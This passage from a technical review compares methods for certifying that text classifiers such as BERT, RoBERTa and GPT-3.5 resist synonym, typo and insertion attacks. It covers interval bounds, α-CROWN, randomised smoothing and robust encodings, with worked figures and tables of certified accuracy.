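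Zhang and colleagues also report a rare figure for plain IBP on a pretrained BERT. Passing intervals through the first layer of BERT-tiny produced bounds about 10¹⁵ wide, because the lower bound on the standard deviation fell towards zero. Enforcing the limit on normalised coordinates would have prevented such a width, but the bounds might still not have been useful. The 3.8% of second-layer cases that IBP proved on the same model relied on first-layer bounds from the polynomial method.

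### The comparison with α-CROWN

α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that tunes the slopes of its lines to tighten the final bound. Zhang and colleagues ran it on BERT-tiny's predictions as well, but it could not handle GELU in their set-up. They replaced GELU with x times the sigmoid of 1.702x, a similar function. The two methods therefore certified different networks. GenBaB had linear bounds for GELU by 2024, so a closer comparison might have been possible.

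| Largest change per coordinate | α-CROWN, altered network, 10 texts | Polynomial method, original network, 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 97% |
| 0.002 | 80% | 95% |

The altered network classified only 90% of the evaluation texts correctly, while the original classified all of them correctly. If the misclassified text counts as a failure for α-CROWN, then α-CROWN certified every correctly classified text at the two smaller settings and 8 of 9 at the largest. With so few texts, certifying one more or one fewer changes the rate by 10 points.

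The running times, 11 to 12 seconds for α-CROWN and 0.7 seconds for the polynomial method, are no more conclusive. Zhang and colleagues ran α-CROWN on a single processor without tuning it, and they warn that the comparison is not meant to rank the methods by speed or tightness. The certificates also differ in that α-CROWN's bounds hold for the whole permitted region by construction, while the polynomial method's depend on an error estimate from samples.

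The original network scored perfectly on the 100 texts, but BERT-tiny reached only 71.1% on the full SST validation set. The texts are therefore not a representative sample, and certifying 95% of them does not imply a certified accuracy of 95% on the full set.

### How large a model

The table lists the main experiments. "All tokens" means that every coordinate of every embedding may move by the stated amount. A certificate is strict if its bound covers the whole permitted region without relying on samples.

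| Verifier and network | Activation and normalisation | Permitted change | Result | Strict | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 3 layers, trained from scratch | ReLU, no division | One embedding, any direction | Average radius 0.072 (Yelp), 0.173 (SST) | Yes | 24–26 s on smaller models |
| α-CROWN, BERT-tiny, 2 layers, pretrained | GELU substitute, standard | All tokens, 0.002 | 8 of 10 predictions | Yes | 12 s |
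| Zhang and colleagues, BERT-tiny, 2 layers, pretrained | GELU, standard | All tokens, 0.002 | 95 of 100 predictions | No | 0.7 s |
| Same method, GPT-2 small, first layer only, pretrained | None reached, standard | All tokens, 0.001 | Top token in 70.2% of cases | Yes | About 5 s |
| Same method, GPT-2 small, 12 layers, pretrained | GELU, standard | All tokens, 0.002 | 20 of 50 next words | No | About 22 s |

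GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is the largest model in the table with a strict certificate. But that certificate covers only which token a first-layer head attends to most, not the model's output. It involves only the first layer's query and key matrices, which hold about 1.2 million weights, plus the embeddings and one layer normalisation.

The largest pretrained network in the table with a strict result for a complete prediction is the altered BERT-tiny, bounded with α-CROWN. It has 4.4 million parameters, but about 3.9 million are token embeddings. Its two transformer layers have only about 0.4 million weights, if their feed-forward layers are four times as wide as the model's vectors, as in BERT-base. The three-layer models of Shi and colleagues have about 1.6 million, and the 12 layers of BERT-base have about 85 million.

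BuFFeT's experiments on TinyBERT show that strict linear bounds can also be computed for a compressed BERT. Their usefulness depends on the certified radius, which can be positive but too small to contain any other word, even when the prediction is robust.

### From a small ball to a set of words

A certified region helps against synonym attacks only if it contains synonyms. *Precise Verification of Transformers* suggests that a certified radius removes the worry about such attacks within its region, but a region that allows changes of 0.002 contains no other token. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour, taking the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The 95 certified predictions therefore do not rule out any word substitution.

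The regions in Shi and colleagues' experiment are larger, but they cover only one or two words. For a single word, running the model on the entire vocabulary gives an exact answer, and Shi and colleagues found the nearest damaging word this way. If any two of the 16 words in a sentence may change and each has eight substitutes, there are only 7,809 sentences to check. A proof becomes necessary when every word may change, because there are then 9¹⁶, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁵, sentences.

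Zhang and colleagues also tried a region built from real text. They enclosed the region spanned by five paraphrases of equal length, which stretched up to 3,500 times as far as the small balls. In BERT-tiny's first layer, the method certified the top token in up to 57% of cases. However, checking the five paraphrases directly takes only five runs of the model, and the points between them are not sentences.

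Linear bounds can handle substitution sets directly. Once the verifier has shown that the margin is at least a sum of linear terms, one for each word's embedding, it can evaluate each term at every listed substitute and take the smallest value, without using a box for this step. For the invented synonym pair with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), this step gives the true margin of 0.5, while IBP's box gives −0.5. If the attacker may replace only a few words, the verifier adds up only the few largest losses. This suits the setting of *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, which limits the number of replacements.

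The linear bounds inside the network must still hold for every combination of substitutes, and they get looser as the substitutes move further apart. Even a typical BERT-tiny token and its nearest neighbour differ by 0.106 in the coordinate where they are furthest apart. This is about 26 times the width of the range, 0.004, over which α-CROWN certified 8 of 10 predictions.

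## Whether other certificates do better than interval bounds

On a pretrained BERT-tiny, bound propagation certifies only regions too small to contain another word. Two other kinds of certificate don't need bounds on BERT's layers. Randomised smoothing derives a guarantee from how often a model predicts each label on many altered copies of a text. Robust encodings map the variants of a text to a set of encodings small enough to check. Two further methods apply interval bounds only to a small network, which either supplies BERT's input or replaces BERT.

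### Voting over random synonyms

SAFER, the smoothing method of Ye and colleagues, starts from a table of synonyms, and the attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms in the table. SAFER also builds a larger perturbation set for each word by following chains of synonyms from it and keeping the 100 words with the most similar word vectors, or all of them if the chains reach fewer than 100.

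SAFER then replaces each word of the text with a random member of its perturbation set, runs the model on the result and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the class the model predicts most often.

Suppose the attacker swaps "good" for "great", and the perturbation sets of the two words share 99 of their 100 members. A random replacement for "good" falls among the shared members 99% of the time, and a replacement for "great" is then just as likely to be any of them. The swap can therefore affect at most 1% of the copies. If the attacker swaps several words, the chance that all the replacements fall among shared members is the product of the separate chances. For any class c, the share of votes g changes by at most

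|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q, with q = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × …),

where X is the original text, X′ is the altered one, and each s is the smallest overlap between a word's perturbation set and that of any of its synonyms.

In the worst case, the leading class loses a share q of the vote and the runner-up gains q, so the prediction is safe if the lead exceeds 2q. For 20 replaceable words with overlaps of 99%, q is 0.18, and with two classes the leading class needs more than 68% of the vote. With overlaps of 95%, q is 0.64, and even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify the prediction.

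Nobody can run the model on every possible copy, so Ye and colleagues use 5,000 random ones and subtract a margin for sampling error from the lead:

2√((ln(1/δ) + ln C) / 2n),

where n is the number of copies, C the number of classes and δ the accepted risk of a false certificate. With δ at 1% and two classes, the margin is 0.046, which raises the required vote in the example from 68% to 70.5%.

Larger perturbation sets overlap more, but they also contain words further from the original meaning. The table shows the effect, in per cent, on a convolutional network that classifies IMDB reviews.

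| Maximum size of perturbation set | Accuracy on unchanged text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

With sets of 1,000 words, the model can prove almost everything it gets right, but it gets much less right.

### Hiding words instead of replacing them

Unlike SAFER, Zeng and colleagues' RanMASK does not need the attacker's synonym table. It makes many copies of the input, replaces random words in each with the mask token that BERT learned to handle in pretraining, and takes a vote over the model's predictions.

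An altered word has no influence on a copy in which it is hidden. If a text has h words, of which k stay visible and d are altered, the chance that a copy shows at least one altered word is

Δ = 1 − (h − d choose k) / (h choose k).

AG News items average 43 words. If each copy of an item that length shows four words and five of the item's words are altered, the probability Δ that a copy shows at least one altered word is 0.40. Even if every such copy switches to the wrong class, the prediction holds as long as the correct class had more than 90% of the vote on the original text.

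With 90% of the words hidden, RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, still classified 91.1% of the news items correctly. Zeng and colleagues report that more than half of the items had certificates against any change to five words. With 40% hidden, accuracy was 96.2%, but the certificates for half of the items covered only one word. Sentiment is harder because it often depends on one or two words. On SST film-review sentences, hiding 70% of the words gave 83.3% accuracy and certificates against two changed words, while hiding 90% reduced accuracy to 49.6%, no better than guessing.

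These certificates depend on an approximation that can fail. An attacker cannot take votes from the correct class on copies that the model already misclassifies, so Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by β, the model's accuracy on copies that show at least one altered position. This is valid if β is right, but β depends on which words the attacker alters. They estimate β with the correct class's overall share of the vote because they found the two nearly equal when the altered positions are random, but an attacker would choose the most important words.

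In a ten-word sentence with three words visible in each copy, any given word appears in 30% of copies. Suppose the model is always right when "superb" is visible and right 70% of the time when it is not. The correct class then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% of the vote. With β at 0.79, the bound for one altered word is 0.79 − 0.79 × 0.3 = 0.55, which is above one half, so RanMASK certifies the sentence. But if the attacker replaces "superb" with a word that makes the model wrong whenever it is visible, the correct class's share falls to 49% and the prediction changes.

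Setting β to 1 avoids the problem but certifies fewer texts. In the news example, the required vote would be 90% instead of about 84%.

Attacks are a poor check on voting classifiers. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, SAFER kept 78.6% accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack when it counted votes, but only 26.1% when it averaged the model's scores. TextFooler changes one word at a time and looks for a drop in the correct class's score. SAFER's votes are so lopsided that changing one word rarely shifts them, so the search stops making progress.

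### Insertions, deletions and changes of order

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of random noise for each kind of edit. It pads every text to a fixed length and keeps the words' embeddings separate from their positions. For synonyms, it samples close synonyms more often than distant ones. For reordering, it shuffles words within groups. For insertions, it shuffles the whole text and adds normally distributed noise to the embeddings. For deletions, it shuffles the text and blanks out each word with a fixed probability.

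Shuffling the whole text deals with the shift in position that an inserted word causes. A text and any reordering of it have the same set of shuffled copies, so word order cannot affect the vote. On IMDB, BERT with the whole text shuffled reached 91.8% certified accuracy against reordering, about the same as an ordinary BERT's 91.5% accuracy on unchanged reviews. Sentiment in these reviews seems to depend mostly on which words occur. Shuffling would probably reduce accuracy more on a task such as SNLI, where order matters.

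Text-CRS covers more kinds of edit than SAFER, but only up to a limited size. For synonyms, it ranks each word's substitutes by similarity and adds up the ranks of those the attacker uses. If the two leading classes have shares p₁ and p₂, a nearly unanimous vote certifies a total rank of up to

−(1/ε) ln(1 − p₁ + p₂),

where ε is 5 divided by the number of synonyms the noise can reach. In the widest setting, with 250 synonyms and 100,000 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a limit of about 444. If 100 words in a review have eight substitutes each, the attacker can reach a total of 800. Text-CRS could not certify such a review against the attacker of Jia and colleagues.

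For insertions, the certified radius is a Euclidean distance between embeddings:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions from the five nearest words and about 11% from the 50 nearest. It is far from a guarantee against inserting an arbitrary word.

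Zhang and colleagues list certified accuracies of up to 92.4% on IMDB without stating a radius. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, so these figures are not comparable with SAFER's, which allow a change to every word. Zhang and colleagues also claim that Text-CRS beats SAFER and CISS, the method of Zhao and colleagues, in every setting. But with the strongest noise on IMDB, they report 84.0% for CISS and 78.8% for Text-CRS.

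### Smoothing a large language model

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it also works for models that users can reach only through an API. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. A prompt first reduces the text to its most important words. CluCERT then makes 1,000 copies, replacing random words with synonyms, mostly from the lexical database WordNet. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes the vote among the copies in that group.

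The average certificate covered changes to 1.58 words on SST, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without the grouping step, the averages were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05. Looking up synonyms made the process about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, an earlier method that uses a language model to fill in hidden words.

These certificates are weaker than they appear. They count changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the original and might change which words the prompt keeps. CluCERT also borrows RanMASK's bound, which assumes that an altered word has no influence on copies where it is hidden. But CluCERT needs the original word to look up its synonyms, so an altered word can influence copies in which it doesn't appear.

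The bound also limits how far an edit can shift the vote over all copies, but CluCERT applies it to the vote within the largest group. Suppose the model labels a group with 60% of the copies positive and a group with the other 40% negative. Discarding the smaller group turns a 60% majority into a unanimous vote, so the bound would certify the text against any edit that affects fewer than about half of the copies. But an edit that moves 11% of the copies from the positive group to the negative group makes the negative group larger, and the vote becomes unanimously negative.

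### Mapping typos to a few codes

Robust encodings avoid sampling. Jones and colleagues use an encoding function to replace each word with a code before the tokeniser splits the text. They then train BERT as usual to classify the encoded texts. A code can itself be a word, so BERT receives an ordinary sequence of tokens. If every typo of a word gets the same code as the word, the attacker cannot change BERT's input.

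To choose the codes, Jones and colleagues take the most frequent words and link any two that share a possible typo. "At" and "abet", for example, can both become "aet". The simplest encoding gives all linked words the same code, which makes every typo harmless. But links form chains, so "at" and "about" get the same code although they share no typo.

A second encoding is a compromise between limiting how many codes a word's typos can reach, especially for common words, and keeping separate the words that a classifier needs to tell apart. Jones and colleagues measure the loss from merging by how far each word's vector lies from its group's average, weighted by frequency. For two words with frequencies a and b, the loss is 2ab/(a + b). The loss from merging "at" with the rare "abet" is therefore only about twice the frequency of "abet", while the loss from merging two equally common words is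 the frequency of one of them.

When words with different codes share a typo, the typo gets the code of the most frequent word. For example, "aet" gets the code for "at". If "abet" has its own code, an attacker can make it produce either that code or the code for "at". A sentence with ten such words has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible encodings, and BERT can classify all of them, which gives the exact robust accuracy.

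Averaged over six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the best system classified 71.3% of texts correctly under every allowed typo. Against a simple attack, BERT with a typo corrector classified 35.3% correctly, and BERT trained on randomly misspelt texts 12.2%. But the best system's encoding lowered accuracy on unchanged text to 76.1%, about ten percentage points below ordinary BERT's 86.2%. The worst allowed typos lowered it by fewer than five more points.

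The method suits typos better than synonyms, because merging all linked synonyms would give "good" and "bad" the same code.

### Keeping interval bounds in a small network

CISS combines smoothing with interval bounds. A shallow encoder processes the words before BERT does, and IBP computes a box that contains the encoder's output for every allowed combination of substitutes. CISS then adds normally distributed noise to the encoder's output and takes a vote among BERT's predictions on many noisy versions. The formula for R gives the distance within which the result of the vote cannot change. CISS certifies the prediction if the whole box lies within that distance of the original text's encoding.

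Suppose the encoder's output has 768 numbers, and the substitutes can move each by at most 0.05. The farthest corner of the box is 0.05 × √768 = 1.39 from the original output. If σ = 1 and the leading class of two gets 95% of the vote, R is 1.64, so the certificate holds. If each number can move by 0.1, the corner is 2.77 away, and the leading class needs more than 99.7% of the vote. The encoder's bounds therefore still have to be tight, but they do not have to be propagated through BERT's 12 layers.

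Zhang and colleagues object that the certified radius R of CISS applies to encodings, not to words. R does not directly give a number of words, but for a known list of substitutes, the interval bounds show how far any allowed substitution can move the encoding, and that distance can be compared with R.

The other approach, EIBC by Wang, Yang and colleagues, does not use BERT. It trains word embeddings so that a word's substitutes lie close together, which shrinks the boxes that enter the network. EIBC also keeps words that are not synonyms apart, because if all the embeddings shrank equally, the network would need larger weights to distinguish words, which would cancel the benefit. Wang, Yang and colleagues then use IBP to train a small convolutional network with these embeddings.

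### Certified accuracy on IMDB

The table compares the certified accuracy, in per cent, of these methods on IMDB when the attacker may replace every word that has a substitute.

| Method and model | SAFER's synonym table | Sets of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IBP training, convolutional network | 79.74 | 74.2 originally, 68.60 in the test by Zhao and colleagues |
| SAFER, convolutional network | 81.16 | – |
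| SAFER, BERT | 87.35 | 69.20 |
| CISS, BERT | – | 75.25 or 76.45 |
| EIBC with IBP, convolutional network | – | 84.78 |

SAFER's 87.35% is far higher than the 20.1% an ordinary BERT scored under attack, down from 91% on unchanged reviews. Most of SAFER's advantage over interval bounds, though, comes from using BERT instead of a convolutional network. On a convolutional network, SAFER beat IBP training by 1.4 points, only slightly more than the sampling error for 1,250 reviews. Switching to BERT added another 6.2 points. The choice of method mattered more on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, where SAFER certified 24.92% with a convolutional network and IBP training certified 14.00%.

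SAFER's result also depends heavily on the synonym table. With Jia and colleagues' synonym sets, its certified accuracy falls by 18 points, to below the 74.2% of their original convolutional network. Much of this drop probably comes from how SAFER builds its perturbation sets. If a chain of synonyms contains fewer than 100 words, they all have the same perturbation set, so swapping one for another cannot change the vote. In Jia and colleagues' sets, one chain connects 19,122 words. Each of these words gets its own selection of 100, so the perturbation sets overlap less and q is larger.

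The two figures for CISS come from different papers. A certified accuracy near 76% on a sample of a thousand reviews has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a different sample or training run could explain the 1.2-point difference. CISS did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it on IMDB reviews that had already fooled an unprotected BERT. It certified only 25.6% of them, compared with 83.8% for SAFER.

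With either figure, EIBC's small network is at least eight points ahead of CISS on BERT, so a larger model doesn't guarantee higher certified accuracy. BERT models the text better, but certifying it can lose more accuracy than the better model adds. IBP applied to the whole of BERT gave no usable result.

Small models do nearly as well as large ones on IMDB, though. On unchanged reviews, the convolutional network of Jia and colleagues reached 89% with normal training, two or three points below BERT. The gap is wider on SNLI, where their bag-of-words model reached 83% and RoBERTa reached 91% in the tests of Zeng and colleagues. A large model could therefore have a looser certificate on SNLI and still match a small one's certified accuracy.

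### What each guarantee covers

None of these certificates applies to an unmodified BERT. The table shows what each one covers in the main experiments. A run is one pass of a text through the model.

| Method | Certified system | Certainty | Allowed edits | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIBC with IBP | The convolutional network itself | Complete | Listed synonyms for every word | About 2 |
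| Robust encodings | Encoding function plus BERT | Complete | One typo in every word, with first and last letters fixed | One per possible encoding |
| SAFER | Smoothed BERT | 99% | Listed synonyms for every word | 5,000 |
| CISS | Encoder plus smoothed BERT | Statistical | Listed synonyms for every word | Many, plus interval bounds for the encoder |
| RanMASK | Smoothed RoBERTa | 95%, if β is right | Any change to a few words | 6,000 |
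| Text-CRS | Smoothed BERT | 99.9% | Synonyms, insertions, deletions or reordering, within a radius | 100,100 |
| CluCERT | Smoothed GPT-3.5 on shortened text | 95%, if the bound holds | Synonyms for a few words | 1,000 |

The confidence levels apply to each text separately. At 99% confidence, up to 10 of every 1,000 texts that don't qualify for a certificate could get one by chance.

Smoothing can also fail in use, because SAFER's certificate concerns the vote over all possible copies, while the deployed system can only sample some of them. The correct class of a certified text keeps its lead after an attack, but the lead may be tiny. If the correct class has 50.5% of the full vote, a sample of 1,000 copies gives the wrong answer about 38% of the time. A system can withhold an answer when the vote is close, but some certified texts then get no answer.

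Voting slows down every prediction as well as certification. A machine that does 1,000 runs a second would need 5 seconds to certify a text with SAFER and 100 seconds with Text-CRS, and a later prediction with 1,000 votes would take another second. EIBC's network and the encoded BERT each need only one run to classify a text.
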